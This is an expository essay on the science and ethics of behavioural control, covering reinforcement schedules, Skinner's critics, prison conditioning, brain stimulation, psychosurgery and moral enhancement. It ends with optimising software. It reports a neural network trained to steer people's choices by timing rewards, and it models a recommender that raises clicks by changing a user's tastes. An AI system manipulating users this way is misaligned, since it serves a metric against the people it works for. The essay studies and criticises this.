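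| Variable ratio | After a number of responses that varies around an average | Fast and persistent, with little pausing | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | For the first response after a set time | A pause, then faster responding as the time approaches | Looking out for a bus that comes every half hour |
| Variable interval | For the first response after a time that varies | Fairly steady | Checking for a reply to a message |

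Suppose one rat gets a pellet on every tenth press, and a second rat has a one-in-ten chance of a pellet on each press. After 1,000 presses, both have had about 100 pellets. After the first rat eats, its next nine presses can't produce a pellet, and it tends to rest. The second rat's next press is always as likely to bring one as any other, so there is never a particularly good time to stop.

The gap widens once the food runs out. The first rat has never made more than nine unrewarded presses in a row, so by the twentieth something has clearly changed. For the second rat, the chance that a given 30 presses in a row all fail is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. While earning its 100 pellets, it will have had about four runs of failures at least that long, and each ended because it kept pressing. It therefore has to press for a long time before it can tell the end of the food from bad luck.

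Ratio schedules also reward speed, because a rat that presses twice as fast eats twice as often. On an interval schedule, pressing faster earns the rat almost no extra food.

Critics of technology often compare phones to slot machines. The comparison fits a feed of short videos fairly well, since each swipe has some chance of bringing up a good one, but it fits notifications less well. Likes accumulate whether or not Ruth looks, so she rarely finds new ones if she looks again a minute later. Her checking is closer to a variable-interval schedule, which tends to produce steady responding at a lower rate than a slot machine does.

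### Skinner's case for designed control

Skinner thought that societies should use these methods on purpose. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a rural community of nearly a thousand people who train their children from birth to cooperate rather than compete. Adults work about four hours a day, and unpleasant jobs earn more labour credits than pleasant ones so that somebody will do them. Six unelected Planners make policy, and most members don't bother to find out who they are. Everyone seems happy and self-directed. A visiting philosopher, Castle, accuses the founder, Frazier, of being a despot, but has no proof.

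In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner argued that genes and past reinforcement determine what people do, so something is always controlling them. Parents who refuse to guide a child leave it to be influenced by friends, advertisers and luck. When we seem to give a person control of their own behaviour, he wrote, "we simply shift from one mode of control to another". Because control is unavoidable, Skinner thought it would be better to design it, and to replace punishments with rewards wherever possible. Time magazine summarised the book's message as "we can no longer afford freedom".

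Skinner was inconsistent about how much behavioural technology could do. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2021) reproduces, he conceded that a behavioural technology "comparable in power and precision to physical and biological technology is lacking". Later in the same book he wrote that the necessary technologies existed and that the problem was getting people to use them.

It also doesn't follow that all causes are alike just because everything people do has causes. Ruth's parents and an advertiser may both control her in Skinner's sense, but her parents also gave her the means to question what they taught.

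### Rogers, Chomsky and countercontrol

The psychotherapist Carl Rogers had challenged Skinner on this fifteen years earlier in a debate published in *Science*, *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956). Rogers accepted much of the science. His *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior* describes psychology as becoming an "if-then" science, which can identify conditions that predictably lead to certain behaviours. But he thought Skinner had neglected the question of power, since somebody would have to decide who controlled whom and for what purpose.

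Rogers argued that science can't settle what purpose rewards should serve. A researcher can find out which rewards make people industrious, but has chosen industry as the goal before the experiment starts. Testing whether industrious societies last longer doesn't help, because then the researcher has chosen survival as the goal. Rogers would have chosen people's capacity to direct their own lives. He pointed to his own style of therapy, in which the therapist deliberately sets up conditions, mainly acceptance and understanding, and clients come to rely more on their own judgement.

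Skinner replied that the therapist was still controlling the client, if only by showing approval, and that a client who seems to choose freely is following what family, school and church have taught. He may well have been right about the therapist, but his reply doesn't answer Rogers's question about purposes, and it ignores that influence can have different results. If one adviser makes Ruth better able to reject the next adviser's suggestions and another makes her less able to, both have influenced her, but only the first has done what Rogers wanted.

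In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1971) attacked the science as well. He argued that Skinner's statements about human life are false if "reinforce" has its laboratory meaning, in which a reinforcer strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and empty if it doesn't. For example, Skinner had translated "you should read *David Copperfield*" as "you will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*". If Skinner only meant that people will enjoy the book, "reinforced" is a vaguer word for "pleased", and none of the findings about reinforcement schedules apply.

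Chomsky's best example is persuasion, which Skinner counted as a weak form of control that works by pointing to attractive consequences. Chomsky replied that, if so, an argument would keep its force even if someone shuffled its steps or replaced some of them with descriptions of nice things. It obviously wouldn't for a rational listener, who needs the conclusion to follow from the premises. Persuasion also isn't always weak. A doctor who convinces a smoker that the habit will end in lung cancer may change the smoker's behaviour more than any system of rewards could.

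This means that a society can reject conditioning without giving up influence altogether, because people can still give one another reasons. It doesn't show that conditioning fails where it applies, and Chomsky carefully separated Skinner's experiments from his speculations about society.

Chomsky objected on political grounds that nothing in Skinner's principles rules out a police state. Skinner wanted a world in which people rarely do anything punishable, and Chomsky pointed out that a camp full of informers, where everyone is too frightened to disobey, would meet that description. Rewards can also be oppressive. A university that promoted only lecturers who repeated approved opinions would punish nobody, but Chomsky thought defenders of freedom would rightly abhor it.

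Skinner's own safeguard was countercontrol, his 1953 term for how people resist those who control them, whether by running away, fighting back or quietly refusing to cooperate. For example, a pupil facing detention may threaten to complain about the teacher, and the teacher may back down. Skinner concluded that a good design holds controllers accountable, and he wanted them to belong to the group they control. Chomsky's police state meets this second condition because its officers are also subject to its laws.

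Countercontrol has a more basic weakness, because people mostly resist what they find unpleasant and Skinner was recommending control that they would find pleasant. He saw this difficulty, and wrote that the real threat was a system of slavery so well designed that it didn't cause a revolt.

### Conditioning in prisons and hospitals

By the early 1970s, American institutions were using reward schemes on people who couldn't leave. In a token economy, patients or prisoners earn tokens for approved behaviour and exchange them for goods or privileges. A privilege is a reward only for someone who doesn't already have it, just as food reinforces only a hungry animal, so staff had a reason to take privileges away first. The Federal Bureau of Prisons ran a programme called START (Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training), in which prisoners began with few privileges and won them back through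 good behaviour.

Public alarm grew quickly, partly because "behaviour modification" had come to mean almost anything. Friedman's *Legal Regulation of Applied Behavior Analysis in Mental Institutions and Prisons* quotes a 1974 newspaper comment that the term covered everything from brain surgery to "Clockwork Orange" conditioning. The director of the Bureau of Prisons told Congress that, in the broadest sense, nearly every Bureau programme was designed to change behaviour.

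*Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification* (1974), a 651-page staff report of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, found widespread and growing interest in methods for predicting and controlling individual behaviour, including brain surgery. The federal government was heavily involved, with several departments and agencies funding or taking part in such research without effective review, guidelines or standards for who could participate. Little had been done to address the questions it raised about freedom, privacy and self-determination.

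Some practices had already changed when the report came out that November. In February the government suspended federal money for behaviour modification programmes, as Oelsner (1974) reported in *Behavior Control Issue Unresolved*. START ended in March, according to Levinson (1975), in *Behavior Modification Programs in Federal Prisons*. In July Congress passed the National Research Act, which required review boards for much federally funded research on human subjects. The report came too late to cause these changes, but the subcommittee's inquiries were part of the pressure that led to them.

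The courts also began to set limits, and Friedman proposed that the law should bar staff from using hazardous or intrusive procedures on competent people without their informed consent, or on incompetent people unless the procedure was in their interest. But he doubted that consent inside an institution is always voluntary. A prisoner who thinks cooperation will bring an earlier release is hardly free to refuse. Friedman didn't want to ban the methods, because some people sincerely want help changing their behaviour. Outside institutions, therapist and client normally agree on the goals and procedures beforehand.

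### From the lever to the phone

The Stanford psychologist B. J. Fogg brought conditioning into software design. His book *Persuasive Technology* (2003), about computers designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour, lists conditioning as one of their tools, along with others such as tailored information and self-monitoring. For example, a program might play a cheerful sound whenever someone finishes an exercise. Fogg later proposed that a behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. If someone is a bit bored and holding their phone, a buzz may be enough to make them open an app.

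The buzz works like the light above the rat's lever, signalling that pressing may now bring a reward. The reward is the likes on Ruth's latest photo. Fogg's examples include products that help people exercise or quit smoking, and his definition of persuasion excludes coercion and deception. The same design works just as well for a company that only wants Ruth to open the app more often.

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that conditioning people's behaviour has become a way of making money. On her account, companies collected more data about their users than they needed to run their services, used it to predict what people would do, and sold the predictions to advertisers. They then found that the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a game in which players walk around real streets looking for virtual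 creatures. Businesses paid to become locations in the game, which drew players to their premises. Zuboff presents such companies as successors to Skinner that pursue profit instead of his social goals.

The *Pokémon Go* example shows a company selling changes in behaviour, whichever theory of the mind is correct. It doesn't show how strong such influence usually is. An advertiser will pay for a change of one visit in a thousand, so the sums that companies earn from influencing people are poor evidence of how much control they have over any one person.

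### Posting for likes

Commentators often called social media a Skinner box before anyone had tested the comparison on a large scale. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander et al., 2021) tested it on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. In a Skinner box, a rat that earns food at a higher rate waits less time between lever presses. The study examined whether people whose posts earn more likes also wait less time before posting again.

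Their model adapts a theory about laboratory animals. Acting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without rewards. In a simple version of the theory, waiting for a time *t* before acting again requires *C/t* in effort and forgoes *R × t* in rewards, where *C* is how burdensome the action is and *R* is the average rate of reward. The sum of the two is smallest when *t* = √(*C/R*). If likes start arriving four times as fast, the best wait is half as long. The model updates its estimate of *R* after each post and adjusts the wait.

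On Instagram, gaps between posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. On forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, the gaps were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter, respectively. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model fitted better than a model in which likes make no difference.

Records like these can't rule out other explanations. Someone on a spectacular holiday may post more often and also get more likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they liked for 25 minutes. The researchers gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes affect the timing of posts, at least over a short session. It isn't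 evidence of compulsion, and the researchers note that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) later found that likes explain only part of the pattern. It compared seven models using 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the response, and they fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. People who posted more often relied more on habit, but differences in reliance on habit accounted for only about 1% of the variation in posting frequency.

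If that is right, hiding like counts might do little for the heaviest posters, and Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface could work better for habitual users. They found no relationship between people's learning patterns and their wellbeing, but their study may have been too small to detect one. The participants had volunteered through a website about happiness, so they may not be typical users. The model also assumes that the number of likes doesn't depend on how soon someone posts again, which is probably false on a platform that gives frequent posters more visibility.

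### A network that learned when to pay

On Instagram, the forums and Twitter, the rewards were other people's likes. In the meme experiment the researchers supplied the likes, but they drew the numbers at random within each range, so no machine was choosing rewards to steer people. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan tested whether a machine could do this in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020). They first trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of volunteers playing simple games. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to steer the imitation, which let them train it for as long as necessary before testing it on real people.

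In the first game, people chose repeatedly between two squares, either of which might pay. Before each choice, the steering network set which squares would pay, with the goal of getting people to choose one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square over 100 choices, so it couldn't give the target more payouts than the other square. People still chose the target about 70% of the time.

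It could do this because a payout on the other square has no effect if nobody chooses that square. Suppose the network favours the left square, and Ruth has just won there twice. She will probably choose left again, so the network can put a payout on the right, where she is unlikely to find it. When she does try the right square, it is usually empty. She reasonably concludes that left is better, because she never sees the payouts she missed.

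In the second game, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. By choosing when each symbol appeared, the network caused almost 25% more mistakes than a random order did. In the third, people invested money over several rounds with the network, which set how much they got back. One version learned to increase its own earnings, and another learned to share the money equally. Only the first game is about the timing of rewards, but the same training procedure worked in all three.

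In *Behavior Engineering Using Quantitative Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025), Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein extended the first result. They ran a competition in which researchers designed reward schedules to bias people toward one of two options. A schedule based on a mathematical model of choice beat those based on general psychological principles.

These were short games with little at stake. Someone who picks the left square 70 times loses almost nothing by it and may have no lasting preference for the left. In the first game, the network also controlled every payout and had a record of every choice. The experiments therefore show that a system can learn to steer people by timing rewards when it has complete control of those rewards. Social media companies have much less control over the rewards their users receive.

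### What the old arguments say about software

Rogers's question about who chooses the purpose also applies to software, but the answer is more complicated. A member of Walden Two could have identified its six Planners. In Ruth's feed, a manager picks a measure such as viewing time, a training procedure finds what raises it, and strangers supply the likes. Possibly nobody decided that she should still be awake at one in the morning. But somebody chose the measure and could choose a different one, so the lack of an identifiable controller doesn't mean that nobody is responsible.

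Countercontrol works less well than Skinner hoped. Ruth can turn off notifications or delete the app, and users have sued companies over addictive design. But the feed continually adapts to each user, so she and a friend can't easily compare how it affects them. Skinner's rule that controllers should live under their own controls doesn't help much either, because a manager who uses the app sees a different feed and is paid more if Ruth keeps watching.

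The dispute about prisons applies only partly to Ruth, because she can leave. Friedman's point about agreed goals may be more useful. If Ruth installs a language app that rewards her for practising every day, she and the app's designers both want her to learn Spanish, and she has in effect asked for the conditioning. But she never agreed with anyone that she should watch more videos. This distinction holds even if Skinner is right about free will, and it counts against some rewards that Ruth enjoys.

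Chomsky's doubts about the strength of the technology are still partly justified. A Skinner box holds a hungry animal, one lever and one source of food. Instagram can influence how many people see Ruth's photo, but it can't make them like the photo, and she also has a job, friends and other apps. The eight-hour difference that Lindström and colleagues found was in a wait of nearly two days. But an app can keep offering rewards for years, and a game of 100 choices can't show how that affects someone.

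## Changing behaviour through the brain and the genes

Rewards only steer people who want them, but someone who could alter the brain, or the genes that help to build it, might change what people want. Writers feared this long before anyone could do it. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world government grows people in bottles and sorts them into castes. It deprives lower-caste embryos of oxygen so that they will grow up content with dull work. Nurses use loud noises and electric shocks to teach babies to hate books, recordings teach children slogans in their sleep, and unhappy adults take a drug called soma. Few people rebel, because few want anything the government doesn't supply.

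*Brave New World* is set about six hundred years in the future. In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) felt "a good deal less optimistic" and thought the nightmare was waiting "just around the next corner". The book has chapters on drugs and sleep-teaching alongside chapters on propaganda and selling, so Huxley evidently saw all four as parts of one problem.

### Lewis on the power to make people

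C. S. Lewis gave an argument for the fear in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. His examples included the aeroplane and the radio, since an airline can refuse to carry a passenger and a radio audience is a target for propaganda. He added that each generation shapes the next, so the first generation able to design its descendants would weaken everyone born afterwards, however good the machines it left them. Only a few members of that generation would do the designing.

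Lewis called these designers the Conditioners. Earlier teachers had tried to pass on a morality, which Lewis called the Tao, that they believed bound them as well. The Conditioners would decide which morality to produce in other people, so they couldn't rely on morality to guide that choice. They would have only their impulses, which come from things like heredity and digestion. Nature would therefore rule the Conditioners, and through them everyone else.

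Lewis's argument about power depends on the Conditioners' methods working, but not on the Conditioners being wicked. He admitted that past educators had achieved very little of what they planned because real mothers and children were obstinate, and he assumed that future science would overcome this obstinacy. If people could undo their design, or inherited the tools that made them, the first designers would have much less power over them.

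Lewis's argument about values is weaker than his argument about power. A mathematician who learns how evolution produced the ability to count still thinks that seven is a prime number. In the same way, a Conditioner could know what causes compassion and remain compassionate. Lewis would say that such a person is still inside the Tao. That is true, but it means people can design minds without leaving it. His conclusion holds only for designers who reject every value they inherited. His argument about power still holds, because even a kind designer decides for people who had no say.

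### Delgado and the bull

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale, came closer than anyone to building what Huxley and Lewis had imagined. He implanted fine wires in the brains of cats, monkeys and eventually patients, and used radio signals to send current through them. His best-known demonstration took place in a small bullring near Córdoba. Many accounts date it to 1963, but Delgado dated it to 1964 in a chapter for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting that Marzullo (2017) translated and discussed in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado's Radio Controlled Bulls*. The New York Times (1965) also reported on its front page that it happened "last year".

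The chapter concentrates on two bulls. Delgado stimulated one of them, Cayetano, in the caudate nucleus, a deep part of the brain involved in both movement and emotion. A current of 0.5 milliamps on the left side turned the bull's head to the left, and 0.7 milliamps made him spin in a full circle. Current on the right side turned him the other way. The second bull, Lucero, charged at Delgado and stopped abruptly when Delgado switched on the current, with the horns two or three metres away. Delgado then got behind a barrier and switched off the current, and Lucero immediately charged again and rammed the barrier.

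Delgado, in *Inhibitory Effects in Animals and Man*, explained the halt as partly a forced movement and partly an inhibition of the bull's aggressive drive. According to *Neurorights in History* (Schleim, 2021), the psychologist Elliot Valenstein disagreed in *Brain Control* (1973). He thought the current had probably interrupted movement in general rather than making the bull less aggressive. If someone could freeze your arm in the middle of a punch, you might be just as angry as before.

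The evidence mostly supports Valenstein. Marzullo reports that similar currents also made bulls stop chewing or walking, and that Delgado's attempt to make docile bulls aggressive produced only movements. Delgado did say that after repeated stimulation the bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes, which freezing alone wouldn't explain. But he published no counts, and apparently nobody examined the brains afterwards to see where the wires had been.

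Delgado's work with monkeys is better evidence that stimulation can affect motivation. He put a lever in the cage of a colony whose boss, Ali, was bad-tempered. Pressing the lever sent five seconds of current into Ali's caudate nucleus. A monkey called Elsa learned to press it when Ali threatened her, and he attacked less on days when the lever was there. The lever gave Elsa power over Ali, which is a small example of Lewis's point.

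### The "psychocivilized society"

Delgado based a social programme on this work. He thought people had learned to control atoms and animals but not themselves, and that genes and upbringing already decide so much that nobody is born free. He proposed a "psychocivilized society" that would use brain science to help people choose more consciously. This resembles Skinner's case for designed control, but Delgado's actual plan was milder than the term suggests. He asked governments to make the study of the mind a national goal on the scale of the moon landing, train more brain scientists and teach the public more psychology.

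An electric current applied to the brain can raise a person's arm against their will, or cause fear or pleasure. But Delgado wrote in *Physical Control of the Mind* that it carries no specific thoughts, so it can't implant an idea, teach someone the piano or change their political loyalties.

Valenstein thought the limits were even tighter. Surgeons can't place electrodes very precisely, and brains differ. The same current can also have different effects depending on someone's history, the situation and what they have learned since the last time. He called the hope of removing aggression alone "modern phrenology", because bad impulses aren't located in a separate part of the brain from useful ones. He also worried that officials who blamed violence on diseased brains would stop looking for its social causes.

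### The dispute over psychosurgery

Meanwhile, surgeons were changing behaviour by destroying brain tissue. Psychosurgery is brain surgery done mainly to change someone's emotions or behaviour. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977) describes its history and the results of a national inquiry into it. American surgeons performed an estimated 40,000 lobotomies, most in the ten years after 1945. The numbers fell sharply once psychiatric drugs arrived and the side effects of lobotomy became known. In the 1960s surgeons began making much smaller cuts, and some doctors suggested that such operations might help prevent urban riots. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin warned that surgeons would eventually operate on dissidents and minorities.

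In 1973, a Michigan court considered whether a man whom the state had confined as a "criminal sexual psychopath" could consent to brain surgery. Researchers wanted to destroy part of his amygdala, a region involved in fear and anger. He and his parents had signed the consent form, and two review committees had approved the operation. But the court ruled that he couldn't validly consent to something so dangerous and uncertain while confined in an institution. It added that freedom of speech protects the freedom to generate ideas, and so protects the brain that generates them. Critics replied that the court, in trying to protect the man's right to make decisions, had taken this one away from him.

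Congress had asked a National Commission to investigate psychosurgery, and its findings surprised people on both sides. Two teams examined 61 adults who had undergone four kinds of operation. More than half had improved significantly, a few were worse, and the teams found no serious impairment that they could attribute to the surgery. The Commission therefore recommended strict review of each case, but not a ban. In *Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, the lawyer George Annas found it remarkable that a body set up to protect human subjects should promote such an experimental procedure. He argued that the Commission had reached this result only by widening the definition of psychosurgery to include some uncontroversial operations for pain. The evidence was also weak, because the 61 patients had not been randomly assigned to surgery and might not have been typical.

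When the Commission considered whether psychosurgery was being used for social control, it found that surgeons were performing only about 400 operations a year. In correspondence covering 600 patients, the most active surgeons reported one Black patient and six Hispanic patients. In its *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare accepted that the surgery could be used for social control but found no sign that it was. The department decided to ban the operations on prisoners, children and anyone unable to consent, but only in programmes it supported, and nobody was performing them in those programmes.

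The bioethicist Willard Gaylin had told the Senate that the feared misuse was unlikely, because a would-be dictator would find television, compulsory schooling and drugs cheaper and easier to use than planting electrodes in 200 million people.

### Designing a child

Choosing someone's genes raises Lewis's problem about generations more directly, since the person affected doesn't exist when somebody makes the choice. Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that people whose parents had chosen their genes might be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives. A teenager can refuse to practise the instrument her parents want her to play, but she can't refuse the genes they chose to make her musical. Habermas thought that such choices would also damage equality, because the child could never change places with the people who designed her. He made an exception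 for preventing severe disease, where one can reasonably presume that the child would agree.

In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the US President's Council on Bioethics doubted that parents would soon be able to order "designer babies", because many genes affect each complex trait. It was more concerned about drugs already in use. A boy who takes a stimulant to sit still in class may learn that his behaviour depends on a pill instead of learning to control himself. The Council also discussed drugs that dull painful memories. These could help a victim of violence, but could also let someone who had done something terrible feel that it wasn't so bad.

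The usual reply is that upbringing also shapes children without their consent, as Ruth's did, and a fifteen-year-old can't go back and have a calmer infancy. Leaving genes to chance doesn't give the child a choice either. And genes don't dictate a life, since a girl with a gift for music can refuse to play. So Habermas drew the line too sharply, but a difference remains. Parents can change how they teach a child if they notice something going wrong, but they choose a genome only once.

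So far, embryo selection gives parents little power to shape a child. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that, with the genetic scores then available, picking the embryo with the best score for intelligence would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average of the batch. Scores have improved since, but choosing among a couple's own embryos still offers far less control than the hatcheries in Huxley's Brave New World.

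### Moral enhancement

Some philosophers think people ought to use such methods to make humanity behave better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the case in a 2008 article and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Human moral feelings evolved in small groups, so people care far more about family and neighbours than about strangers or the distant future. It is also much easier to do harm than good. Almost any driver could kill several people, but few could save several. As technology spreads, more people will be able to kill millions. Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral education may be too slow, and that scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they argued that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, because the people who most needed it would be least likely to volunteer.

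On their own premise, a treatment would have to work on almost everyone. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. That is 8,000 people out of eight billion. A treatment that reformed 99% of them would leave 80, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

It is also unclear what the treatment should do. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Someone who thinks we should save as many people as possible would call that a moral decline. Experiments on oxytocin, a hormone people often associate with trust, suggest it can make people favour their own group, which is close to the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu want.

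John Harris objected that moral enhancement of this kind would take away the freedom to do wrong. He quoted *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argued that there is no virtue in doing right if people can't do wrong. He also thought that ethics depends on reasoning, and that stronger feelings can interfere with it. For example, a deep aversion to violence might keep someone from stopping a murderer.

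Persson and Savulescu replied that good people are already like this, and that a kind woman who couldn't bring herself to torture a child is no less free than a sadist who could. That is a fair answer if the treatment gives a person's reasons more weight and leaves the person able to think about them. It doesn't cover treatments that simply prevent certain acts, and Persson and Savulescu went on to defend one of those too.

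### The God Machine

In a 2012 article, Savulescu and Persson imagined the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. It doesn't intervene when people lie or cheat in small ways. But when someone intends to do something gravely immoral, such as murder, it changes the intention at once, and the would-be murderer seems to have had a change of heart. Most people never form such intentions, so the machine never intervenes in their lives. Savulescu and Persson accepted that it limits the freedom of those it does affect, but they thought that preventing murder could be worth the loss.

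Harry Frankfurt described a similar case in 1969. Black wants Jones to perform some action and can control Jones's brain, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thought that Jones was fully responsible for what he did, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. If so, people who never think of murder deserve as much credit under the God Machine as they do now, which counts against Harris's view.

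One objection to Frankfurt concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that causes already fix what Jones will do. If the sign is only a rough guide, Jones might still have decided differently. The God Machine avoids some of this by intervening only once the intention has formed, so people can form a wicked intention but not keep it. A real device would have to guess, though, and when a crime is rare, even an accurate device can flag far more innocent people than future criminals. Suppose a city of a million people contains ten future murderers, and the device correctly identifies all ten but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would then alter the minds of about a thousand people who would never have killed anyone.

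Frankfurt's example is also about responsibility, which is not the same as freedom. Jones may deserve full credit for his decision, but he still has good reason to want Black to lose the power to override it. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, control reduces freedom even when nobody uses it, and how much depends on who can change what is controlled. A machine that blocks murder this year could block strikes next year, and people would experience the new rule as a loss of interest in striking. A law against murder also restricts people, but they can read it, break it and campaign to repeal it.

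### Implants that adjust themselves

Discover's *The Man Who Fought a Bull With Mind Control* describes an early device that read the brain and responded to it. Delgado used it to give a chimpanzee an unpleasant sensation whenever its brain produced a certain signal. The animal learned to stop producing the signal and grew quite subdued. Delgado predicted that a computer might one day recognise anxiety, depression or rage in a patient's brain and trigger stimulation to suppress it. Doctors now use devices that read and respond to the brain, though for much more modest purposes.

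In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported treating a woman with severe depression by detecting a pattern of activity in her amygdala that accompanied her worst symptoms and responding with a few seconds of current in another brain region. She improved quickly, although a single case can't show how much the timing of the current mattered. In 2025 the US regulator approved an implant for Parkinson's disease that continually adjusts its current to the patient's brain signals.

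Such implants can change what people want. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. With the current on he could move, but he was manic and ran up debts, while with it off he was sensible but bedridden. His doctors switched it off and asked him which he preferred, and he chose to have it on, even though it meant living in a psychiatric hospital. Because the current could be switched off, the doctors had an unusual chance to consult the man as he was without the treatment, and could compare his answers in the two states. But this didn't establish why his answer with the current off should count for more.

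Lawyers have started to write rules for these devices. Schleim lists four proposed "neurorights": cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty includes access to the technology and protection from having it forced on you. Psychological continuity protects people's sense of being the same person over time. The Dutch patient shows that someone might reasonably agree to give some of it up.

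Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court heard a complaint from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought a headset made by the American company Emotiv. The headset records electrical activity through the scalp, and the company kept the data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the authorities to examine the product. The case was about reading the brain, so it offers little guidance on devices that change behaviour. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a legally non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology that covers both uses. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity.

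### From the electrode to the conversation

Anyone who wants to change a person through the body first needs access to it. Delgado had to sedate the bull and drill through its skull, and he said that nobody could have hidden the equipment on its head. With a patient, someone can usually refuse the procedure beforehand, and there is a scar, a prescription or at least a medical file to inspect afterwards. A chatbot needs only a user who is willing to type, and a log may preserve every word without showing which of them changed the user's mind. Words can also give a person a particular idea, which Delgado said electricity couldn't do. But the user can argue with a chatbot, which isn't possible with electrical stimulation of the motor cortex.

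The Michigan court asked whether a confined man could consent to an operation with unknown effects. Ruth isn't confined, but she agreed to advice about funds, not to a year of influence on her taste for risk. Her change may also be harder to reverse than the Dutch patient's. Lucero charged again as soon as the current stopped, but closing the app won't restore Ruth's old caution, and nobody can return her to her earlier state to ask what she would have preferred.

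Lewis's question about who chooses the values is as hard to answer about her adviser as Rogers's question about purposes was about her feed. The God Machine's builders would at least have to list the intentions it blocks, and people could argue about that list.

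## How an optimising system can learn to change its users

A feed rewarded for clicks may get more of them by changing a user's tastes than by serving those tastes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this danger in *Human Compatible* (2019). Most research on it uses mathematical models and simulated users, which can show what training produces when tastes respond to items in a particular way, but not how often real feeds change people's tastes to get more clicks.

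### A decision process that includes taste

Researchers usually model a feed as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. For Ruth's feed, the action *a*<sub>t</sub> is the item shown at step *t*, and the reward is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't. The state has to include her current taste, θ<sub>t</sub>, because it affects what she clicks. The rule for the next state, *P*(θ<sub>t+1</sub> | θ<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>), then gives the chance that an item changes her taste.

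Let *R*(θ, *a*) be the probability that someone with taste θ clicks item *a*. A system with a horizon of *H* steps picks items to maximise the expected value of

*R*(θ<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + *R*(θ<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *R*(θ<sub>H−1</sub>, *a*<sub>H−1</sub>).

Each click counts under whatever taste Ruth has when she makes it. The sum has no term for the change from θ<sub>0</sub> to θ<sub>1</sub>, so changing her taste does not in itself lower the sum, and it raises the sum whenever the new taste brings in enough extra clicks.

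The software doesn't need to represent her taste for this to happen. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. A feed that records only clicks has identical data on them, but Alice is more likely to click a story about national politics next. Their tastes therefore affect the reward even though the feed doesn't record those tastes. The software can learn by trial and error that showing certain items early leads to more clicks later, without anyone or anything working out why.

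### Two steps are enough

Suppose Ruth clicks a neutral item, such as general business news, with probability 0.5, and a niche item, such as a story about robotics shares, with probability 0.4. Each niche item has a probability of 0.5 of giving her a lasting taste for the subject. Once she has it, she clicks niche items with probability 0.9 and still clicks neutral ones with probability 0.5.

A one-step system shows the neutral item, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A two-step system compares two plans:

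- Neutral twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 expected clicks.
- Niche first, then the best item for the resulting taste: 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.10 expected clicks.

The second plan gives up 0.1 clicks now to gain 0.2 later, so the system shows Ruth the item she is less likely to want. By her original taste, a niche item is still worth only 0.4, so this plan is worth 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.85. That is less than the first plan is worth by the same measure, even though the second plan gets more clicks.

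A longer horizon widens the gap. Over ten items, a system that keeps showing Ruth niche stories until she develops a taste for them gets about 8.0 clicks on average instead of 5.0. By her original taste, those ten items are worth about 4.0. Discounting later rewards, as many systems do, doesn't help much here. If a click one step later counts for a fraction γ of a click now, the niche plan still scores higher over two steps whenever γ is above 0.5.

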